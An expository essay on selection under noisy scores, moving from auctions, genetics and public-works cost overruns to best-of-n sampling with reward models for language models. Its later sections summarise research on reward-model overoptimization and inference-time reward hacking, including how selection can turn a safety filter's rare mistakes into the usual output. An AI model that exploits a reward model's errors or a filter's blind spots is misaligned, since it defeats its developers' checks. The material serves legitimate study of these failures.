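Kagel and Levin expect learning to be slower in real companies, where results take years and people change jobs before they see them. Feedback can also make the measure worse when the people who produce the estimates have a stake in the outcome. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when the bidding department began taking more off the geologists' estimates, the company won very few auctions. Geologists can't drill on land their company doesn't own the rights to, so they raised their estimates. This couldn't happen in the laboratory, where nobody could change the estimates.

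### Genes that pass the threshold

Geneticists use the term "winner's curse" for a problem that involves no bidding. To find genetic variants that affect a disease, they compare the DNA of people with and without it at a million or more places in the genome. With so many tests, chance alone would produce thousands of results that looked significant by ordinary standards. They therefore usually report a variant only if its estimated effect is at least about 5.45 standard errors from zero.

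A variant with a small effect can pass this threshold only if luck makes the effect look bigger. If the errors are normally distributed, the results are as follows, with effects in standard errors:

| True effect | Chance of passing | Average estimate if it passes | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.8 | 93% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.1 | 22% |
| 8 | 99% | 8.0 | 0.2% |

If a thousand variants have a true effect of 3, about seven of them will pass, and their effects will look almost twice as large as they are. When another team tests those seven in new people, the estimates will fall by about half on average, even if the original team did nothing wrong.

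This is the disappointment Smith and Winkler described, except that a threshold selects the estimate instead of a contest. The loss comes when researchers act on the inflated number. Suppose a second team plans a replication with an 80% chance of detecting the published effect at the 5% level. If the true effect is 3 and the published one is 5.8, the team will recruit less than a quarter as many people as the first study did, and its real chance of success will be about 30%. Like the oil company, the team has based its spending on a number that was selected for being high. If the replication fails, the team may conclude that a real effect was a false alarm.

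### Deception or selection in public works

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, report that 86% of the transport projects in their data went over budget, and that the average overrun was 28%. They blame human bias, saying that some planners are too optimistic and others knowingly understate costs to get projects approved ("strategic misrepresentation"). Part of their argument is that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low.

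Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) show in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that projects can tend to go over budget even when the estimates are honest. Honest mistakes might balance out over all the projects anyone considers, but governments build only some of those, and they favor the ones that look cheap. For example, suppose three designs for a bridge would all cost the same, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. If the government builds the design with the lowest estimate, it will go over budget unless all three estimates were too high, which happens one time in eight. So 87.5% of its bridges will go over budget without anyone lying. Real designs differ in cost, which weakens the effect, but governments also discard many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate for them, which strengthens it.

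Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then had the best ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns of about 15%, and errors with a standard deviation of 50% produced overruns of about 30%. Average overruns in the 21 studies they compare this with range from 0 to 50%. The chosen projects were still much better than projects picked at random. In their model, a government that responds to overruns by selecting more strictly will get better projects, but those projects will fall further short of their estimates.

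Eliasson and Fosgerau chose the size of the errors in their simulation, so it shows that selection could produce overruns this large, but not that it did. They acknowledge that they "cannot refute" Flyvbjerg's conclusion.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues were still making the statistical argument five years later, but they also have better evidence. They cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, including one with a planner who had repeatedly raised the passenger forecasts and lowered the cost estimates to satisfy a local politician competing for a federal grant. Another planner told Flyvbjerg's team, "You know that the budget is too low", but said it was hard to tell the politicians. Selection can't explain these statements, though we can't tell from interviews how much of the 28% comes from lying.

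Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) also argues that optimism can't be the main cause, because experienced forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. This argument is weaker against selection, because a forecaster whose estimates are right on average over all projects has no mistake to learn from. The people who choose the projects would have to learn instead, as the bidders did in the laboratory.

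### What data could settle it?

The most useful evidence would come from projects that nobody built. Suppose a team with no stake in the outcome made new, unbiased estimates for every project on a list, including the rejected ones. If selection is the whole explanation, the new estimates should be higher than the old ones for the chosen projects, lower for the rejected ones, and about the same overall. If promoters lied or were too optimistic, the new estimates should be higher overall. To tell lying from optimism, investigators would also need to compare the figures planners submitted with the ones they privately believed.

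Other comparisons are less helpful because selection and deception predict the same thing. Selection should cause larger overruns when more projects compete for the same money, but so should deception, since promoters then have more reason to lie. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that political bias dominates in big projects and cognitive bias in small ones. But if big projects are also harder to estimate, selection could produce larger overruns in them too.

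In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish projects from the national plan to completion. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the plan and the point where it was ready to build. After that they hardly rose, and final costs were 4% above the estimates at the final decision. The government rarely drops a project that is already in the plan, so projects are selected mostly on their early estimates. The pattern of cost increases fits selection, and also fits deception, because promoters have little reason to lie once their project is safe. However, the agency that plans and builds the projects has little to gain from lying, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects.

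Eliasson's data also suggest another explanation. Costs rose by 20% or less for half of the projects before they were ready to build, but rose enormously for a few, and the most common change was close to zero. Planners may have been estimating the most likely cost of each project, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go very badly. Such estimates would be too low on average even if nobody lied and the government built everything. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found that overruns in the Netherlands were about as common as underruns but larger on average, and rejected honest error as the main reason. However, a few projects with very large overruns could also produce that pattern.

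Eliasson doubts that anyone can work out how much each cause contributes, but argues that, whatever the answer, governments should investigate more projects than they can afford to build, and cancel the ones whose costs rise too much. Adding the same percentage to every early estimate would make budgets more accurate but wouldn't change which projects look best, just as shrinking equally noisy scores doesn't change their ranking.

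## When does stronger selection make the chosen option worse?

When scores and true values both followed normal distributions, a chooser got a better option by comparing a hundred than by comparing ten. With other kinds of noise, comparing more options can lead to a worse choice. But however noisy the scores are, the option with the highest score is on average at least as good as one picked at random, provided the options are independent draws from the same pool and the noise is independent of true value.

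### A limit on bad luck

Suppose the clerk tests a strong poison and a weak one among the twelve tins, and the weak one wins because it was tried on sickly rats. If the two tins had swapped cages, the strong poison would have had the sickly rats and would have won by more. For every case in which luck lets the weak poison win, there is therefore an equally likely case in which the strong one wins, so the strong poison wins at least as often. The same argument works for any two options, so an option's chance of winning never falls as its true value rises.

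Call that chance p(V). With n options, it averages 1/n, and the winner's expected true value is

n × E[V × p(V)] = E[V] + n × Cov(V, p(V))

Here E[V] is the average true value in the pool, which is also the expected true value of a random pick. A covariance is negative only when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Since p(V) never falls as V rises, the covariance can't be negative, so the winner is on average at least as good as a random pick.

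The left side of this equation is a version of an identity that *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses to study selection by score. An option wins if all n − 1 rivals score lower, so p(V) is the average of F(U)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(U) is the share of the pool that scores below U.

The limit applies only to the average, so an unlucky clerk can still order the worst poison on the shelf. The limit also depends on the noise being unrelated to value. In titotal's simulation, the donor who took the highest estimate did no worse than chance on average, because the speculative charities were as good on average as the grounded ones. If the speculative charities had been worse on average, that donor could have done better by choosing at random.

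Independent noise can therefore cause a decline but not harm.

### Bargains and misprints

The example of the tenant looking for a cheap flat shows how a decline happens. Suppose one flat in ten is a real bargain, and one advertisement in a thousand has a misprint that makes the flat look better than any correctly advertised one. Misprints are equally common among bargains and other flats, and if the list has several, the tenant picks the flat with the biggest misprint.

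If the list has no misprints, the tenant gets a bargain whenever the list includes one. If it has a misprint, the tenant picks the flat with the misprint, which has the usual 10% chance of being a bargain.

| Advertisements compared | Chance of getting a bargain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 10% |

The tenant does best with about 45 advertisements, when the chance is 95%.

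### Why the tail of the noise matters

Misprints are a crude example of heavy-tailed noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about it. They take the model U = V + X, with V and X independent, and look at the average true value of options that score at least t. As t rises, this average returns to the plain average of the whole pool if three conditions hold:

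- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, it is almost always because one draw was very large by itself. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. Formally, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p greater than 1.

Power-law and log-normal noise are subexponential, but normal noise is not. The theorem is about thresholds, but it also applies to picking the highest-scoring option, because the winner must beat the runner-up's score, which acts as a threshold that rises as n grows.

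To see why the tail of the noise distribution matters, suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. To score at least t, a good option needs noise of at least t − 1 and a worthless one needs noise of at least t. The share of good options among those scoring at least t therefore depends on how much less likely noise of at least t is than noise of at least t − 1.

With normal noise, a higher score is stronger evidence that an option is good. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, a good option is 12 times as likely as a worthless one to score at least 2, and 39 times as likely to score at least 3. But noise with the same variance could instead follow a power law, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x for any x above 1. A good option is then only 1.37 times as likely as a worthless one to score at least 10, and 1.03 times as likely to score at least 100. A score of 100 is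 hardly any evidence of value, because noise above 100 is almost as likely as noise above 99.

| Options kept | Share that are good, normal noise | Share that are good, power-law noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top half | 72% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 90% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 97% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 99% | 57% |
| Top millionth | over 99% | 51% |

When selection is mild, power-law noise does less damage, because most of its values are close together and its variance comes from a few huge ones. Someone who checked only the top half of the options would conclude that the power-law score was the better measure.

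Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result for light-tailed noise. Suppose true value has no upper limit and, for noise X, the ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normal noise. Then the expected true value of the options above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Exponential noise is in between. With the same variance as before, a good option is always about 3.2 times as likely as a worthless one to pass a high threshold, so the share of good options among those that pass rises to 76% and stays there. Gui and colleagues prove that one of these three patterns always occurs when the true values are bounded and the noise is independent with a regular enough tail. With normal noise the winner's expected value approaches the maximum, with exponential tails it levels off, and with heavy tails it returns to the average. They also show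 that it cannot decline if the noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal and exponential noise are both log-concave.

### A correlation of 0.99999

Stronger selection can make the chosen option worse even when score and true value are highly correlated. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through a case where the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the noise follows a power law. The noise has a standard deviation only 1/256 as large as the true value's, so the correlation between score and true value is about 0.99999. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value first rises, then falls sharply back to the average of the whole pool.

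They suggest, as a rough rule for noise like this, that keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of at least 0.99995.

Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and true value can become negative. With power-law noise, an option that needed a lot of luck to pass the threshold tends to overshoot it by more than one that needed only a little. The worst options that pass needed the most luck, so they tend to have the highest scores.

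El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a "strong" Goodhart's law and describe further selection as harmful to the goal. It is a decline rather than harm in the sense used here, because the goal falls from its peak but never below the average of the pool. In their computations with log-normal noise, the goal appeared to rise, fall and then rise again, though they warn that the numbers may not be reliable. Any such recovery would have to be temporary, because log-normal noise is subexponential and the theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies.

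These theorems describe what eventually happens as the number of options grows, but that may take a very large number of options. Gui and colleagues simulated choices among up to 512 options with noise from Student's t-distribution, whose heavy tail gets thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the winner's true value always peaked and then fell. With 30, it was still rising at 512 options, although it must eventually fall. They also prove that flaws in a small top fraction of the scores have little effect until there are enough options that one is likely to score in that range. If the score is misleading only for the top thousandth of options, someone who compares ten options can lose at most 1% of the range of true values. So someone who has seen results improve up to a hundred options can't be sure that they will keep improving up to a thousand.

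### Three answers

Harm requires errors that are related to value. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example involving a language model and a reward model, which is a model that scores the language model's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The language model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often it comes up | True quality | Score |
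|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the model has learned to reward. C is the worst answer, but it has so much of that feature that it gets the highest score. Because C is rare, the score still has a 0.88 correlation with quality and looks like a good measure.

In Gans's example, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The average quality of its answers starts at 0.743 and falls towards 0.4 as the training gets more aggressive.

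The same thing happens without any training if someone draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If C comes up at all, it wins. Otherwise A wins if it comes up, and B wins only when every answer is B. The expected quality is therefore

0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ

| Answers drawn | Chance that C wins | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
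| 2 | 4% | 0.808 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

Drawing more answers mostly replaces B with A up to four answers, and mostly replaces A with C after that. With 19 or more answers, the selected answer is worse on average than a single answer taken without looking at its score.

Testing the winner again wouldn't expose this error, as it could with a cage of sickly rats, because the reward model misjudges this kind of answer consistently. C would score 0.64 every time, so averaging many scores from the same model wouldn't help. Someone would have to judge the answer's quality in another way.

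The guarantee against harm fails because the worst answer has the best chance of winning. The cottages by the motorway were a similar case.

### When bad options have noisier scores

Stronger selection can make the chosen option worse when bad options have more variable scores, even if those scores aren't too high on average. Gui and colleagues show that if the noise is normal but its spread depends on true value, then as n grows the winner's true value approaches whichever value has the noisiest scores, which may be the worst in the pool. In one of their simulations with noisier scores for worse options, the winner's true value fell by 1.94 from its peak and ended below that of a random pick. This can happen even when the score usually ranks pairs of options correctly. In one case where selection failed, the score still put the better of two options first 83% of the time.

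Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers are higher on average by d, but the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation that is larger by s, and both follow normal distributions. With a few answers to choose from, the higher average matters more, so accuracy rises. With many answers, the larger spread matters more, and accuracy falls towards zero. The top scores of the wrong answers catch up with those of the right answers at roughly

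n = exp(d² / 2s²)

If d is 1 and s is 0.5, that is about 7 answers. If d is 2 with the same s, it is about 3,000. These figures only roughly indicate where accuracy peaks, but a modest improvement in the average score can greatly increase the number of answers needed before the problem appears.

In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued that the people who perform best can be less able on average than those just below them when extreme results are a sign of unreliability.

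For example, suppose that half of all fund managers are careful and half are reckless. Careful managers earn 6% a year on average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and reckless ones earn 2% with a standard deviation of 15. A manager who earned 10% last year has about a 72% chance of being careful. One who earned 30% is almost certainly reckless, because careful managers very rarely earn that much. An investor who picks last year's best manager out of ten will therefore usually get a reckless one and do worse on average than an investor who picks at random.

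An investor who knew these figures could avoid the harm by choosing the manager who earned 10% over the one who earned 30%. This is another case of shrinkage, and it doesn't require watching any manager for another year, but the investor does need to know that bad managers' results vary more.

### How far can the goal fall?

The chosen option's expected true value can't fall below the pool's average if the noise is independent of true value. If the noise depends on true value, it can fall below that average, and without limit if true value has no lower bound.

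El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this with an example in which every option is worth zero or less and very bad options are exponentially rare. The noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so the usual checks of average error and variance would not reveal a problem. But worse options have noise with thicker tails. The highest scores therefore come increasingly from terrible options, and the expected true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity as selection gets stricter.

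This example violates the independence assumption. Equal averages and equal variances don't make up for this, because extreme scores depend on the whole shape of the tail. There is also no floor on how far the goal can fall. If no option could be worth less than −10, the expected goal couldn't fall below −10 either.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the noise are independent. They first let the two be normally distributed and correlated. If the goal varies more than the noise, the expected goal rises without limit as selection gets stricter, whatever the correlation. They call this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even though the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks to zero.

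The condition that the goal varies more than the noise is essential. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. Then an option with a score of m is worth −m/4 on average, so the expected value falls without limit as the score rises, even without heavy tails. This measure is bad at every level of selection, because higher scores go with lower value throughout the pool. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the score and the goal are positively correlated overall, and higher scores go with lower value only at the top.

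In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the noise has a heavy tail, and the goal averages 1 and can't be negative. Options with a lower goal tend to have more noise. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls to 0. They call this "strong" because the goal goes to its minimum, whereas the 2024 paper used the word for a negative correlation among top scorers. Surprisingly, the expected goal falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, because an option then needs an even lower goal to produce the same extreme noise.

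### When the score leaves something out

A score without noise can also lead to a bad choice if it measures only some of the things that matter. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a 2020 model of this by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which no agents respond to the proxy. Neth uses "proxy failure", a term from John and colleagues, for cases where maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

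In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true value depends on several features of the world, and the proxy depends on only some of them. Raising any feature uses resources, which are limited. They prove that maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. If any of those features were above its minimum, someone could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

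Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither can be negative, and a combination is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best feasible combination has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But if the proxy is happiness alone, maximizing it gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if happiness and beauty both start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. The same example can be treated as a one-shot choice, in which someone draws allowed combinations uniformly at random and keeps the one with the most happiness. A random combination has an average total of about 3.8. The average total is 5.1 for combinations with a happiness of about 3.7, but only 4.25 at maximum happiness, where beauty is zero. Comparing more combinations therefore raises the average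 total at first and then lowers it, though it stays above that of a random pick.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition, compactness, under which maximizing the proxy can reduce true value without limit. It requires that, for any level of true value, the worlds at least that good that the available resources allow form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower limits on features. Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because true value can fall without limit only if some neglected feature can fall far enough. In the example, the lower limit on beauty prevents this. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it rules out any measure of true value that has a lower limit, and proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

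Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible world has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy omits. Maximizing the proxy then falls short of the best feasible outcome. Actual Balance holds if the current world has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every feasible world with only the minimum of that feature would be worse than the current one. Maximizing the proxy then makes things worse than doing nothing.

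For example, a philosophy department might try to maximize the number of papers it publishes. If its papers currently have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance, Actual Balance holds. The department may still gain at first from publishing more. Neth stresses that the results concern only the final outcome of maximizing and don't show how soon things start to get worse.

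Neth thinks the most plausible remedy is to stop when true value starts to fall, although it may be hard to tell when that happens. Someone who chooses only once can't stop halfway, so they have to decide in advance how many options to compare.

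## What happens when a reward model picks a language model's answer?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so someone who asks it the same question sixteen times will usually get sixteen different answers. Best-of-n relies on this variation. The language model writes n answers independently, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score.

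This is one-shot selection on an imperfect score. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights of either model, so the same language model and reward model handle the next question. An answer can't respond to its score either, just as a tin of poison couldn't. The main difference from the clerk's twelve tins is scale. A language model can write as many answers as someone will pay for, so researchers have studied the effects of selection with up to tens of thousands of options.

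### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how much it changes the mix of answers that comes out. Their usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it takes the probability of getting that answer with selection, divides it by the probability without selection, and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms over the answers that selection returns. For best-of-n, using natural logarithms,

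KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the answers the language model might give that score below a given answer. Selection makes that answer n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winning answer.

| n | KL | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
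| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The formula is exact if no two answers tie. It gives only an upper bound if the same answer can come up more than once, because it counts identical answers as different. Suppose a language model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. Best-of-16 will almost always return whichever has the higher score, which makes that answer about twice as likely as before. The true divergence is therefore about log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84. The formula is close to exact for long answers, because they rarely repeat word for word.

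The divergence measures how far the answers have moved, not whether they have improved. If each possible answer were assigned a fixed arbitrary score, selecting by those scores would move the answers just as far as selecting with a good reward model.

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. If one answer in ten thousand is terrible but gets the top score, best-of-16 will return it about once in 600 questions, and best-of-1,000 about once in ten. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that when a safety model first filters out the answers it flags, selection can turn the filter's rare mistakes into the usual result, even if its average error is tiny.

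### A reward model in place of people

To find out when true value starts to fall, researchers have to measure it for many values of n, which would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (weights), and they defined true value as the score it gave.

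A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same questions, and the gold model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and checked the gold scores of the answers it picked.

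As n grew, the winners' proxy scores kept rising, but their gold scores rose and then fell. A simple curve fitted the gold scores well:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here the gain is the selected answer's average gold score minus that of an answer taken without selection, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at d = a/b, beyond which selection makes the answer worse on average.

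Since d grows slowly with n, losing the gain takes far more answers than reaching its peak. If the gain peaked at 19 answers, for example, it would fall to zero at about 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's shape using results for up to 1,000 answers, and then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

As the proxies got larger, gold scores improved and b fell smoothly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it a lot.

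A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. The disappointment, which is the gap between the winners' proxy and gold scores, was also about the same, so in this experiment it had little to do with how good the language model was.

These results are averages over many questions, and single questions are much less tidy. Gao and colleagues give the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

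| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model picks the right answer at n = 10 but worse ones at larger n. However, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, and few people would agree with that. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, so the experiment doesn't account for the gold model's own error. Gao and colleagues list this as the experiment's main limitation.

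### The same proxies with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used the proxies for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next round of answers. This is a feedback loop in the narrow sense, because the scores in one round change the options in the next.

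The gold score again rose and then fell, but along the curve d × (a − b log d), with different values of a and b. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved the score less than best-of-n, and it also did less of the later damage. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the last, so the divergence builds up quickly, whereas best-of-n stays close to the original model. Some of the changes that reinforcement learning makes also have no effect on either score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

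The methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score reached a higher peak. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early.

The decline therefore doesn't depend on the loop, since the same proxies produced it when used only to select among answers from a fixed model.

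### When the answer is right or wrong

In mathematics, researchers can measure true value without a gold model, because an answer is either right or wrong. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n on several sets of questions, including the school-level word problems of GSM8K, using five language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each question, a language model wrote about 20,000 answers, and the researchers repeatedly sampled as many as 8,192 of them and kept the one with the highest score.

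With the weakest of their four reward models, one from the OpenAssistant project, accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell as n grew. The results for the language model Mistral-7B show how much depends on the reward model. They give the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with standard errors of about 2 percentage points:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 answers | Huang and colleagues' remedy |
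|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% |

Choosing the answer that the OpenAssistant reward model scored highest out of 8,192 gave worse results than taking the first answer. This happened with all four language models for which Huang and colleagues give exact GSM8K figures, with losses of 3% to 12%. On a set of harder problems, Mistral-7B lost 20% with the same reward model but gained 133% with Llama-RM.

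Huang and colleagues compared the reward models' scores for right and wrong answers to one of the questions. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer. On a question like that, picking the highest-scoring answer will always give a right one if enough answers are drawn.

They also prove that a small average error doesn't guarantee a small error in the winner. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) over ordinary answers. Since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, the winner's mean squared error is at most n × ε², so its typical error is at most √n × ε. If true value runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, this limit is 0.2 for 16 answers and reaches 1, the whole range, at 400. The winner's error is usually much smaller, but Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows almost this fast.

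### Remedies

Huang and colleagues' remedy puts a limit on how much more likely any answer can become, however many answers the language model writes. They call it inference-time pessimism, because it allows for the possibility that a very high score is a mistake. It works in three steps:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find a cut-off λ such that (score − λ)/β, counted as zero for answers below the cut-off, averages exactly 1. The number β sets how cautious the method is.
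3. Pick an answer by lottery, giving each one a chance proportional to its value of (score − λ)/β.

An answer with a top score is thus more likely to be picked, but not certain to be. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, selection can make an answer at most 11 times as likely, even with a million answers, while the limit with best-of-n would be a million times.

In the table, this caution turned a 12% loss into a 4% gain with the worst reward model, but gave up part of the gain with the best one. Those figures use the best value of β, while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 answers. When Huang and colleagues let best-of-n use a well-chosen n instead, the two methods did about equally well. The cautious method's advantage is that drawing too many answers does much less harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar advantage for another method based on pessimism, whose accuracy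 on GSM8K kept improving with n while that of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

Another approach is to choose the n at which expected true value peaks. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat best-of-n as a case of the winner's curse. Their method, HedgeTune, calculates this n from a sample of answers whose proxy scores and true values are both known. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When the setting λ is zero, every answer has the same chance, and as λ grows, the top-scoring answer becomes almost certain to be picked.

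One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single request. True value was set equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the score rose. Even when only the top 5% of answers were affected, the tuned lottery did 10% better than best-of-n with about 50 or more answers. Best-of-n would be expected to run into trouble at about that number, since the highest-scoring of 50 answers falls in the top 5% more than nine times out of ten.

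They also ran a more realistic test with a gold reward model and small proxies, each trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Their language model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Where the true value rose and then fell, the tuned methods reached its peak and avoided the decline. Some proxies made the answers worse from the start, and in those cases the best policy was not to select at all.

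If true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, then the expected true value of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. A developer who finds a peak can then be sure there isn't a higher one later. The condition seems a reasonable guess for many reward models, but it has to be checked. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true value, which is too general. Suppose the top half of answers by score are right, except for those between the top 1% and the top 0.01%, which are wrong. Then a single answer is right 49% of the time, the highest-scoring of 10 is right 90% of the time, the highest-scoring of 1,000 is right 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 is almost always right.

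### Is the error noise?

A reward model's errors come from features of the answer, such as length, whereas the clerk's came from luck. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons used for training, the reward model may score long answers highly even when the extra length adds nothing.

An error like this can still behave like noise in the model U = V + X, as long as X is independent of V. It can stay the same from one test to the next. If the answers that get too much credit for their length are otherwise as good as the rest, selecting them is like selecting a poison that scored well because of the rats it happened to be tested on. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, in which choosing by an imperfect proxy selects for noise along with value. But if very long answers also tend to be worse because they ramble, the error is related to value, and selection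 can do harm.

Gao and colleagues argue that the simplest kind of noise can't explain their results. If value and noise are normal and independent, the expected true value always rises with the score. In the earlier example with equal variances, the winner's true value was 1.09 with ten options and 1.77 with a hundred. Dividing each by d gives 0.92 and 0.93, so true value rises in almost a straight line as d grows. Gao and colleagues' curve would also be straight if b were zero. They suggest that noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score at first, and that the downward bend comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

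Independent noise could also cause a decline if it were heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two real reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were an OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (words and pieces of words). Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might point to a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that would get an extreme score from Starling. The chat model would write the highest-scoring text they found less than once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts, so best-of-n would never come across it.

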